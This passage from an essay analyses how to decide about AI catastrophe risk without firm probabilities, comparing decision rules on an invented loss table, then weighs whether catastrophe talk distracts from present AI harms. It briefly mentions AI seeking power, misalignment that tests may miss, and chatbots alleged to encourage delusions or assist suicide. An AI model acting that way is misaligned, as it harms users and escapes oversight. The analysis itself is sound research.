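Increasing *w* from 25% to 75% raises the risk from 4% to 8%. This increase is serious but much smaller than the gap between the superforecasters in the tournament and the leaders at the summit, so being wrong about the pace of AI can explain only part of their disagreement.

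The tournament's organisers later brought together two groups of forecasters, one worried about AI and one sceptical, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects mattered little. The worried group's most important questions tended to be about alignment, and the sceptics' about deadly technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. By that standard, the break-in at Hugging Face should interest the sceptics more than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The groups' estimates were also closer for longer periods, so part of the dispute was about when a disaster might come.

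There is no comparable record for forecasts of catastrophe itself, and waiting will not supply one quickly. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true chance of extinction in the next decade is 10% or 0.1%. If humanity is still here in ten years, Bayes' rule tells them to lower their confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%

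## How can one decide without a firm probability?

Governments and companies have to decide without a trustworthy probability of catastrophe, because nobody can check the forecasts until it is too late to act on them. They can ask experts to report how uncertain they are, which a single percentage doesn't show. They can also use decision rules that require only a rough range of probabilities, or no probabilities at all.

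### What a single percentage hides

Suppose someone is about to roll a six-sided die but has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses this die to separate questions that people often treat as one. Only one face in six definitely has a star, so the Belief in a star, meaning the degree to which the evidence supports it, is 1/6. Two faces are definitely blank but the other four could all have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. A sensible person asked for a probability might answer 1/3, because one of the three faces they have seen has a star.

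An expert's view of AI catastrophe can take the same form, as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that catastrophe will happen, N the certainty that it won't, and I the remaining ignorance. They add up to 1, and

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts can therefore both report a 25% chance of extinction and mean very different things. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to have all the relevant information and finds three times as much reason to expect survival as extinction. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way. The Plausibility of extinction is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

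The formula for probability leaves out I, so using it means assuming that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the evidence at hand. That assumption is fragile when there is so little evidence. If the more ignorant expert's C rose from 0.001 to 0.003, the reported probability would double from 25% to 50%, whereas adding 0.002 to the other expert's C would hardly change the 25%.

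Lohn applies this to a study in which sceptical forecasters put the risk at 0.1% and worried ones at 25%. The sceptics might have had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then have had the same Belief in catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't think this happened, because the groups' explanations suggest that their Beliefs differed too, but nobody could tell that from the two percentages alone.

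The method works less well for combining experts' estimates. One expert might be 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20%. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard formula gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn admits that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts have had less practice estimating Belief than probability.

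Officials can get most of the benefit without these formulas by asking how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would show whether an expert's 25% reflects a detailed case or a guess. Lohn suggests that large Plausibility figures might motivate more aggressive policy. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because any outcome that nobody has studied has a high Plausibility, including a disaster caused by a badly planned halt to AI development.

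### Describing futures and pricing them

Experts can report their ignorance only about outcomes they have thought of. Scenario planning, which involves describing several futures and testing a plan against each, is a way to think of more. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, recommends it as a complement to forecasting. For example, three possible dates for human-level AI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe give nine scenarios. Planners don't need to forecast which scenario will occur if their plan works in all nine, and if it works in only some, they at least know what they need to forecast.

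*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five scenarios, each with more than one ending, that differ in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it. In "The Plateau", a shortage of good training data slows progress by late 2026. In one ending, the slowdown lasts and cheap, useful AI spreads widely. In the other, a late breakthrough reaches openly released models and sets off a wave of automated hacking. The slowdown has not happened, but the scenario was useful in 2025 if a reader realised from it that their plan depended on one.

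The number of scenarios grows very quickly as planners add detail. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law that used five features of the future, which gave 486 combinations. The study examined most of the features one at a time, so it could not show how they interact. Another study had 14 features and 15,116,544 combinations. It collected expert forecasts of each feature, then used a computational method to find the four scenarios that best captured clusters of those forecasts. This brought back the dependence on forecasts that scenario planning was meant to reduce.

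Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose to combine stories with prices. Their model is the American terrorism insurance programme, which requires insurers to estimate their losses from detailed attacks that have never happened. For AI, the process would go like this:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
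2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates for disasters that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts another.

The underwriters have to be independent of the writers, because people who have spent weeks making a story convincing are badly placed to judge how likely it is.

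An imagined event with a yearly frequency λ and an average loss ξ has an expected cost of λξ a year. A disaster that underwriters expect once in 200 years, with losses of $40 billion, would add $200 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who studies only past disasters and notices a share π of the imagined ones by chance. That estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ. If π is a quarter, the analyst would miss $150 million of the $200 million.

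This result depends on the underwriters being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "reality check" on a disaster that hasn't happened, and they model the underwriters' errors as random, with no tendency to be too high or too low. If all the underwriters share a mistaken assumption, pricing more stories will repeat the mistake. Insurers who underprice hurricanes lose money and learn from it, but nobody would be left to collect on a policy against extinction. The method suits disasters that cost billions of dollars better than those that could end humanity, though it could still improve estimates of the early links in the longer chains.

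### Three options and an unknown risk

People still have to make decisions, no matter how they state their uncertainty. Suppose a government doesn't know whether the risk from advanced AI is low or high. It can carry on as before, fund safety research, or halt development of the most advanced systems. The table gives invented losses for each option at each risk level.

| Option | Loss if the risk is low | Loss if the risk is high |
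|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 |
| Fund research | 2 | 40 |
| Halt | 35 | 20 |

Halting does more harm if the risk is low, because people then give up benefits they could have had safely. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a country that wrongly joined the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose could forgo economic, scientific and medical gains and fall behind countries that kept going. If the risk is high, a country that halts could still suffer losses, because other countries might not comply.

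An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost everyone agrees on rejecting dominated options. None of the three options here is dominated, so the government needs a further rule to choose among them. Dominitz and Manski hold that no single rule is best for such choices.

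### Expected value

The standard rule is to multiply each loss by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the lowest total. If *q* is the chance that the risk is high, the expected losses are

carry on: 100*q*

fund research: 2 + 38*q*

halt: 35 − 15*q*

Research has the lowest expected loss whenever *q* is between about 3% and 62%. People who put *q* at 5% and at 60% disagree enormously about AI and should still make the same choice. Even at 1%, research would cost only 1.4 units more than carrying on. (*q* is the chance that the high-risk column is the true one, so it is not the same thing as a p(doom).)

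The best case for expected value is that it accounts for both how likely and how bad each outcome is, often without requiring a precise probability. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives a simple example, called breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having wherever in that range the benefits fall.

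Expected value can also make small changes in probability look very important. Gowers, describing why his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wants mathematicians to work on AI safety, calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation:

0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

This works only if the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points. Reducing a 10% risk by 0.1% of itself would lower it by only 0.01 percentage points, which would be worth a tenth as much.

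Nobody has measured whether a group of mathematicians could achieve such a cut, and their work could even raise the risk, since safety research sometimes makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development. If the work had a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected gain would fall to 1.6 million lives, which would still be an excellent reason to do it. If the two chances were equal, the expected gain would be zero.

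A more basic objection is that enormous stakes can make almost any probability seem worth acting on, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose the future could contain 10¹⁶ people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth 10,000 lives in expectation, so a government that followed the rule strictly might close a hospital to pay for it. Assuming an even larger future could justify schemes that are even less likely to work.

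Defenders of AI safety work reasonably reply that many people who have studied the risk put it at several per cent, and that households insure against much less likely fires. But this reply concerns the total risk. One grant or one researcher could have only a tiny effect on it, and then the objection applies again, especially if the case for the work depends on counting all future generations.

Expected value also requires agreement on what to count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the lives of people who exist now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

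(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. One reply is that the same arithmetic would approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, and most people would find that monstrous. Average years of life therefore leave out something that matters, such as whether those who bear the risk have agreed to it. Bostrom's result also depends on leaving out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. He notes that, when they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

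Delaying the launch of advanced AI can be worthwhile even in Bostrom's framework, as long as people use the time to make it safer. If people have 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year. With a 20% chance that a launch today would kill everyone, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut that chance by more than about two percentage points. If safety research made no progress, people would die during the delay and the risk would be no lower.

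*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to uncertain, safety-critical decisions, partly because it handles poorly the harms that nobody can quantify. Expected value is therefore most useful for finding the assumptions a decision depends on, and much less useful for producing a final answer when people disagree about them.

### When is it better to be safe than sorry?

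The precautionary principle is an attempt to act without waiting for good probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces much of the principle's appeal to cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm until it was too late to prevent severe damage. In the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread conference statement is stronger and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

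Few people would object to the Rio version, but it doesn't specify which measures to take. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) points out that the stronger version rules out every option, including inaction, because a government trying to avoid every risk would find risks on all sides. Halting AI might prevent a takeover, but it might also delay a cure for a deadly disease or leave the technology to a less careful country.

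A more exact version is the worst-case rule, or maximin, under which one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, the worst outcomes are 100 for carrying on, 40 for research and 35 for halting, so the rule favours halting.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates its appeal with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets the player shot, and the other pays $50 or earns a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner holds that the rule is reasonable under four conditions:

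- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.
- The threats are realistic.

Extinction is unacceptable, and the published probabilities are unreliable enough to satisfy the first condition for many purposes. Whether the threat is realistic depends on the causal chain, which is more convincing if people have observed or tested its links than if it rests entirely on argument. The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy. Someone with an incurable illness may care a great deal about what AI could do for medicine, and Bostrom's argument assumes that the gains are enormous. The condition is easier to accept for a short pause than for a permanent ban, because a pause would delay most of the benefits rather than prevent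 them.

In his 2024 paper, Sunstein takes seriously the objection that the rule is trivial. If avoiding catastrophe means giving up almost nothing, everybody already agrees to do it, and if it means giving up a lot, Gardiner's condition about gains fails. Sunstein rejects the common complaint that only an infinitely cautious person would follow the rule, because it applies only when people know the probabilities, and the rule is for cases where they don't. He also rejects the view of some economists that such cases never arise, but he accepts that they are rare, since regulators can usually give at least a range for a risk, such as 1% to 5%.

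Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. In the table, halting's worst case is only five units better than research's, and halting loses 33 units more if the risk is low. That 33-unit difference has no effect on which option the worst-case rule selects. If research reduced the high-risk loss to 34 instead of 40, the rule would favour research, though the table would have barely changed.

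This indifference to the size of gains and losses is the rule's main failure. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but allows that it can be attractive if the worst outcomes are bad enough or if nobody can assign probabilities. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argued for some extra caution partly because politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits come long after they have left office.

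Past uses of the principle should also make people humble. Gardiner considered genetically modified crops a good case for precaution, and the philosopher Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power. Sunstein observes that both examples now look badly out of date. They show that thoughtful people can apply the principle to a threat that later looks much smaller, though they don't show that AI is safe.

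### Minimising regret

A less extreme rule, minimax regret, compares each option's outcome with the best outcome people could have achieved in the same circumstances. The difference is the option's regret, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if the risk is low | Regret if the risk is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 80 | 80 |
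| Fund research | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Halt | 35 | 0 | 35 |

Minimax regret selects research without requiring an estimate of *q*. It counts the benefits that people might needlessly give up, which the worst-case rule can ignore. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reaches a similar judgement about climate policy, finding that the worst-case rule is often too conservative and minimax regret less so.

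People sometimes confuse the worst-case rule with minimax regret, but the two agree only in special cases, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, might make no difference because the lake would recover anyway, or might fail while harming the animals that drink from it. If the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as 5, the worst result of acting is 17 and the worst result of doing nothing is 12, so the worst-case rule favours doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 for acting and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours the treatment. A rule that sounds more cautious can therefore favour leaving things alone.

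Minimax regret works best when researchers have several rival models and can calculate what would happen under each. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy, using 100 model structures built from published research. In that study, guarding against errors in the models led to faster emissions cuts. No comparable set of models exists for AI, so anyone applying the rule today would have to guess most of the losses.

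The rule's main failure is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose someone adds a permanent worldwide ban to the options, with a loss of 90 if the risk is low and 0 if it is high. The lowest loss in the high-risk case falls from 20 to 0, so the largest regret becomes 40 for research, 35 for halting and 90 for the ban. The rule now favours halting, even though the losses from research and halting have not changed. A lobbyist could therefore influence the result by proposing an extreme policy they did not intend to see adopted.

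### A choice that does acceptably well

A robust choice does acceptably well over the whole range of plausible assumptions, even if it isn't the best under any of them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for finding such choices. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes the method's purpose as using computers to make better decisions instead of better predictions.

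Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, explain the method through a climate policy study by David Robalino and Lempert, which compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together. Robalino and Lempert built a model of people and firms choosing what energy to use, and found 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions. They calculated each policy's regret in different futures and looked for what made it do well or badly. Combining the policies could work better than the tax alone if, among other things, people differed in what they wanted and could learn about a new technology by adopting it. Finally, analysts using the method search for futures where the preferred policy fails, and revise the policy if they find one.

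This search for failures is the strongest reason to use the method. For example, a government can learn that its plan would fail if the pace of AI progress suddenly doubled, without first agreeing on how likely that is. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds that involving the public and decision-makers in the analysis could help people who distrust each other's forecasts talk about policy.

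Someone still has to decide how much regret is acceptable. If the government in the table will tolerate a regret of up to 25, only research qualifies. With a limit of 40, halting qualifies too, and with a limit of 15, no option does. Mogensen and Thorstad found no details in the method on how to set this limit. They also ask why anyone should settle for a good enough option if a better one is available.

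They also object that the method may bring probabilities back in implicitly. An analyst who prefers the policy that does well in the most scenarios in effect treats every scenario as equally likely. If the computer generated 900 futures with high risk and 100 with low risk, a halt would look very robust, but only because of how someone had set up the program. It is safer to use the scenarios to find out where a policy fails than to count how often it succeeds.

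For AI, most of this is still a proposal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says the method's suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 blog post, says that probabilistic forecasts have multiplied but that its author has not seen anyone use computers to explore AI futures in this way.

### Keeping options open

Governments don't have to settle everything now. If they expect to know more later, it can be worth paying to keep an option available, even one they would not choose today.

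Suppose the government spends the same 2 units on tests that will reveal which column of the table is true. If the risk is low, it carries on. If the risk is high, it halts late, with a total loss of 25, compared with 20 for halting at once. The expected loss of this plan is

2 × (1 − *q*) + 25*q* = 2 + 23*q*

Waiting for the tests is better than either carrying on or halting immediately if *q* is between about 3% and 87%. So even a government that thought the risk was probably high could have good reason to wait.

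The calculation assumes that the tests work and that the government can act on the results. If the tests miss a high risk half the time, and a missed warning leads to the full loss of 100, the average high-risk loss rises from 25 to 62.5. The plan then beats the other two only if *q* is between about 5% and 44%. If the government learns the truth but can no longer halt, perhaps because the system has already spread beyond anyone's control, the plan loses 2 if the risk is low and 100 if it is high. Carrying on is better in the first case and no worse in the second, so the plan is dominated.

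The main weakness of waiting as a strategy for AI is that people may not notice the danger until they can no longer reverse it. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from misalignment, and several of the causal chains end with people unable to reverse what has happened. The case for waiting is stronger if someone has already prepared the means to stop.

American guidance on regulation, in force until 2023, advised agencies that they might defer a decision while they gathered data, but warned that waiting would have drawbacks too. Sunstein notes that an agency without enough information to decide usually also lacks the information to calculate whether delay is worthwhile. Whatever the government does, it will lose some options. If a country halts its AI industry for ten years, it may not be able to catch up with its rivals, and people who die in the meantime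 can't benefit from a treatment discovered later.

### What if the research doesn't work?

All the results in favour of research depend on it reducing the high-risk loss from 100 to 40. If it reduced that loss only to 99, the expected loss from research would be 2 + 97*q*. This is lower than the expected loss from carrying on only if *q* is above about 67%, and lower than that from halting only if *q* is below about 29%. No probability meets both conditions, so research would never be the best choice. Carrying on would be best up to about 30%, and halting above that.

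The other rules don't favor research either. Its largest regret is now 79, compared with 35 for halting, and its worst loss is 99, compared with 35 for halting. Neither alternative alone dominates research, but a 95% chance of carrying on combined with a 5% chance of halting would be better in both cases, with average losses of 1.75 and 96.

Research that costs 2 units has to bring the high-risk loss below about 95 to be the best choice for at least one value of *q*. For someone who puts *q* at 10%, it has to bring the loss below 82. If research brings the loss down to 40, as originally assumed, that person could double their estimate of *q* to 20% or halve it to 5% and still choose research. If they learned that research would only bring the loss down to 99, they should stop funding it, even if they were certain that *q* was exactly 10%.

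## Does attention to catastrophe come at the expense of nearer harms?

Preventing a catastrophe takes money, research time and public attention that could go to something else. Some of the AI industry's best-known critics think this comes at the expense of people whom AI is already harming. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Three days later, four of the researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They objected that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, such as exploited workers and data taken without payment, and warned against letting a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" distract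 people from these.

The charge of distraction combines three claims, and evidence for one may say little about the others:

- **Talk of catastrophe draws public concern away from present harms.** In University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker worries about "where the spotlight isn't". She and her co-authors think technology leaders know that fear of far-off calamities can eclipse the harms their products do now.
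- **It draws away money and researchers.** Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, argued that effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations and careers to where they do the most good, was driving the AI research agenda.
- **It shapes law in developers' favour.** Alex Hanna and Emily Bender write in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that company research reports misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They call the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 toothless.

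### Harms that people already face

Researchers have documented some of the nearer harms in detail. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm used by American hospitals was sending too few Black patients for extra care. It used patients' expected healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were, and less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

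Other alleged harms are now before the courts. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints accuse the chatbot of encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting suicide and violence or failing to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different age groups.

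The loss of jobs is easier to measure than its cause. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The study points to AI as a possible cause, but ChatGPT was less than six months old in April 2023 and interest rates had risen steeply, so AI probably doesn't explain all of it. A present harm can therefore be real even when nobody knows how much of it is due to AI, which makes the common contrast between present and speculative harms too simple.

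### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern directly. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. Others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how great their impact would be.

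In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The strongest evidence for the critics' view came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). But the third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 (calculated from the published p-value). Reading such headlines once probably reduces concern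 about immediate harms only a little, if at all.

An experiment in which people spend a few minutes with five headlines can't show the effect of years of coverage. More fundamentally, a person can become more worried about two things at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. Jecker's complaint is mainly about who controls public attention, which the experiments didn't test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

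People who want the public to take catastrophe seriously may even need to talk about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote this ten months before Coxon resigned, and news of the resignation reached far more people than most campaigns do.

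### What worries AI researchers

AI researchers also worry mostly about nearer harms. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, to answer the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand, and existential risk came up in 3.4% of them (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

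| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% is a poor measure of how many researchers take catastrophe seriously. Adding alignment and control, disempowerment, and a further category for advanced AI (2.0%) brings the total to as much as 10.4%. Few of those who wrote "malicious use" described a specific use, so some may have been thinking of engineered pandemics. The question also asked for people's greatest worry, not a probability, and someone can worry most about misinformation because it is happening now and still give extinction a 5% chance.

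The survey is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction has displaced researchers' other concerns. If it had, more of them would presumably have mentioned extinction. But the worries researchers state don't show what they work on, which depends heavily on who pays them.

### Where the money and the researchers go

Funding to prevent an AI catastrophe is growing fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose figures add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These figures are rough guesses, and some money is counted twice. More than half of the 2026 total is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving is allocating to catastrophic risks, which can include threats other than AI.

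There seems to be no comparable tally for nearer harms. The largest pledge is probably Humanity AI, in which ten foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year. Comparing it with the $1.85 billion would be misleading, because Humanity AI is one coalition, while Manifund tries to cover a whole field. The pledge also excludes government grants, university salaries and company spending on content moderation. The categories also overlap, because the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, includes AI's effect on young people among its priorities.

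Even a large funding gap wouldn't prove diversion, which depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. Manifund's figures imply growth of nearly $1.3 billion in a year. If 5% of that, an invented figure, would otherwise have gone to work on nearer harms, that work would have lost about $64 million, almost two-thirds of a year's spending by Humanity AI. A diversion too small to notice in the larger field could therefore hurt the smaller one. But much of the money comes from donors who were already committed to preventing catastrophe, and any causes that lost funding may be outside AI. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* alleges that the movement used global poverty to attract donors while its leaders cared about AI. On that account, AI safety would have taken money from malaria nets rather than from research on biased algorithms.

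Gebru's point about influence is stronger than the point about totals. A few donors can decide which problems a young field studies, and some owe their wealth to the industry under study. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that future growth in safety funding depends partly on AI companies' stock-market listings.

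The figures on publications are better. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers, which cover discrimination, privacy and other harms to people, rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed roughly steady even as safety papers overtook them.

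Most of those safety papers have little direct connection to catastrophe. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of them. Only 28 of 2,182 were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Much safety research never appears at these conferences, so 28 is an undercount of the field's work on these topics, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that doomsday scenarios dominate academic AI.

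Silva and Oduro are more worried about the people safety research leaves out. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities, and only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups. They acknowledge that this result is partly due to their definitions, which assign most work on bias to ethics. Even so, papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem, although the fault lay in a safety measure.

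Researchers in the two fields also rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Their labels are based on keywords and may exaggerate the split, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. If most researchers do stay in one field, though, competition would appear more in whom universities and companies hire than in how individuals divide their time.

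### What lawmakers have done

The claim about law is the easiest to compare with events. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, went through the distraction argument premise by premise and found it largely unsupported. In 2024, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that executives in the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy debates by playing down the dangers of their products, so companies hardly need talk of extinction to gain influence. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

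In 2025, US lawmakers passed laws on both catastrophic and nearer harms. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. That autumn, California adopted a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Two weeks later, it adopted one on companion chatbots that includes rules for conversations about suicide.

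Some protections against nearer harms were delayed or threatened, but mostly for reasons other than concern about catastrophe. Colorado postponed its law against algorithmic discrimination after businesses complained about the cost of complying. The House of Representatives voted to block states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, including laws on both kinds of harm. Supporters of the measure cited innovation and competition with China, not the risk of extinction. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

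The 2026 elections followed a similar pattern. The campaign group Leading the Future had more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and Hashim and Irwin describe its aim as discouraging AI regulation. That spending would make little sense if alarm about catastrophe reliably produced laws that suited developers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, within two months of Coxon's warning.

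A narrower version of the claim, about companies' safety frameworks, is better supported. California's law on advanced models requires large developers to publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which gives them considerable influence over what the law covers. Silva and Oduro found that most such frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, however widespread, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Civil rights law still applies to discrimination in decisions made with software, but leaving it out of a framework can affect which tests a company builds and how its safety staff spend their time.

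### Certain harm to some, uncertain harm to all

Even if attention to catastrophe takes nothing from nearer harms today, someone with a fixed budget still has to choose between the two. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has said that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter", in an interview that Silva and Oduro quote. But the same reasoning would justify ignoring malaria or war. A person who spends a year in prison because of a faulty face match has still lost that year, whatever happens to humanity afterwards.

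The economist Charles Jones makes a better case in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, without counting future generations. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of national income annually. The United States gave up about 4% of its income during COVID-19 to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones's figure is the value of removing the whole risk, so a programme that would remove only part of it justifies less spending.

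That condition is where the case for nearer harms is strongest. Suppose $10 million would certainly save 100 people from something AI is doing now. Counting only people alive today, the same money spent against extinction would do as much good if it lowered the probability by

100 / 8.2 billion ≈ 1 in 82 million

Nobody could tell whether a grant had met this target, even though it looks easy to meet. People who fix a biased hospital algorithm, by contrast, can check the referrals a year later and try something else if nothing has changed.

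Fairness matters too. Jecker observes that most people in the technology industry needn't fear that a biased algorithm will refuse them a loan or parole. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* discusses the charge that wealthy parties in the global North try to reduce future suffering while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering", although it accepts that existential risks deserve some attention. Wronging people is also different from failing to help them. A company whose product discriminates owes its victims a remedy, even if it funds research on pandemics.

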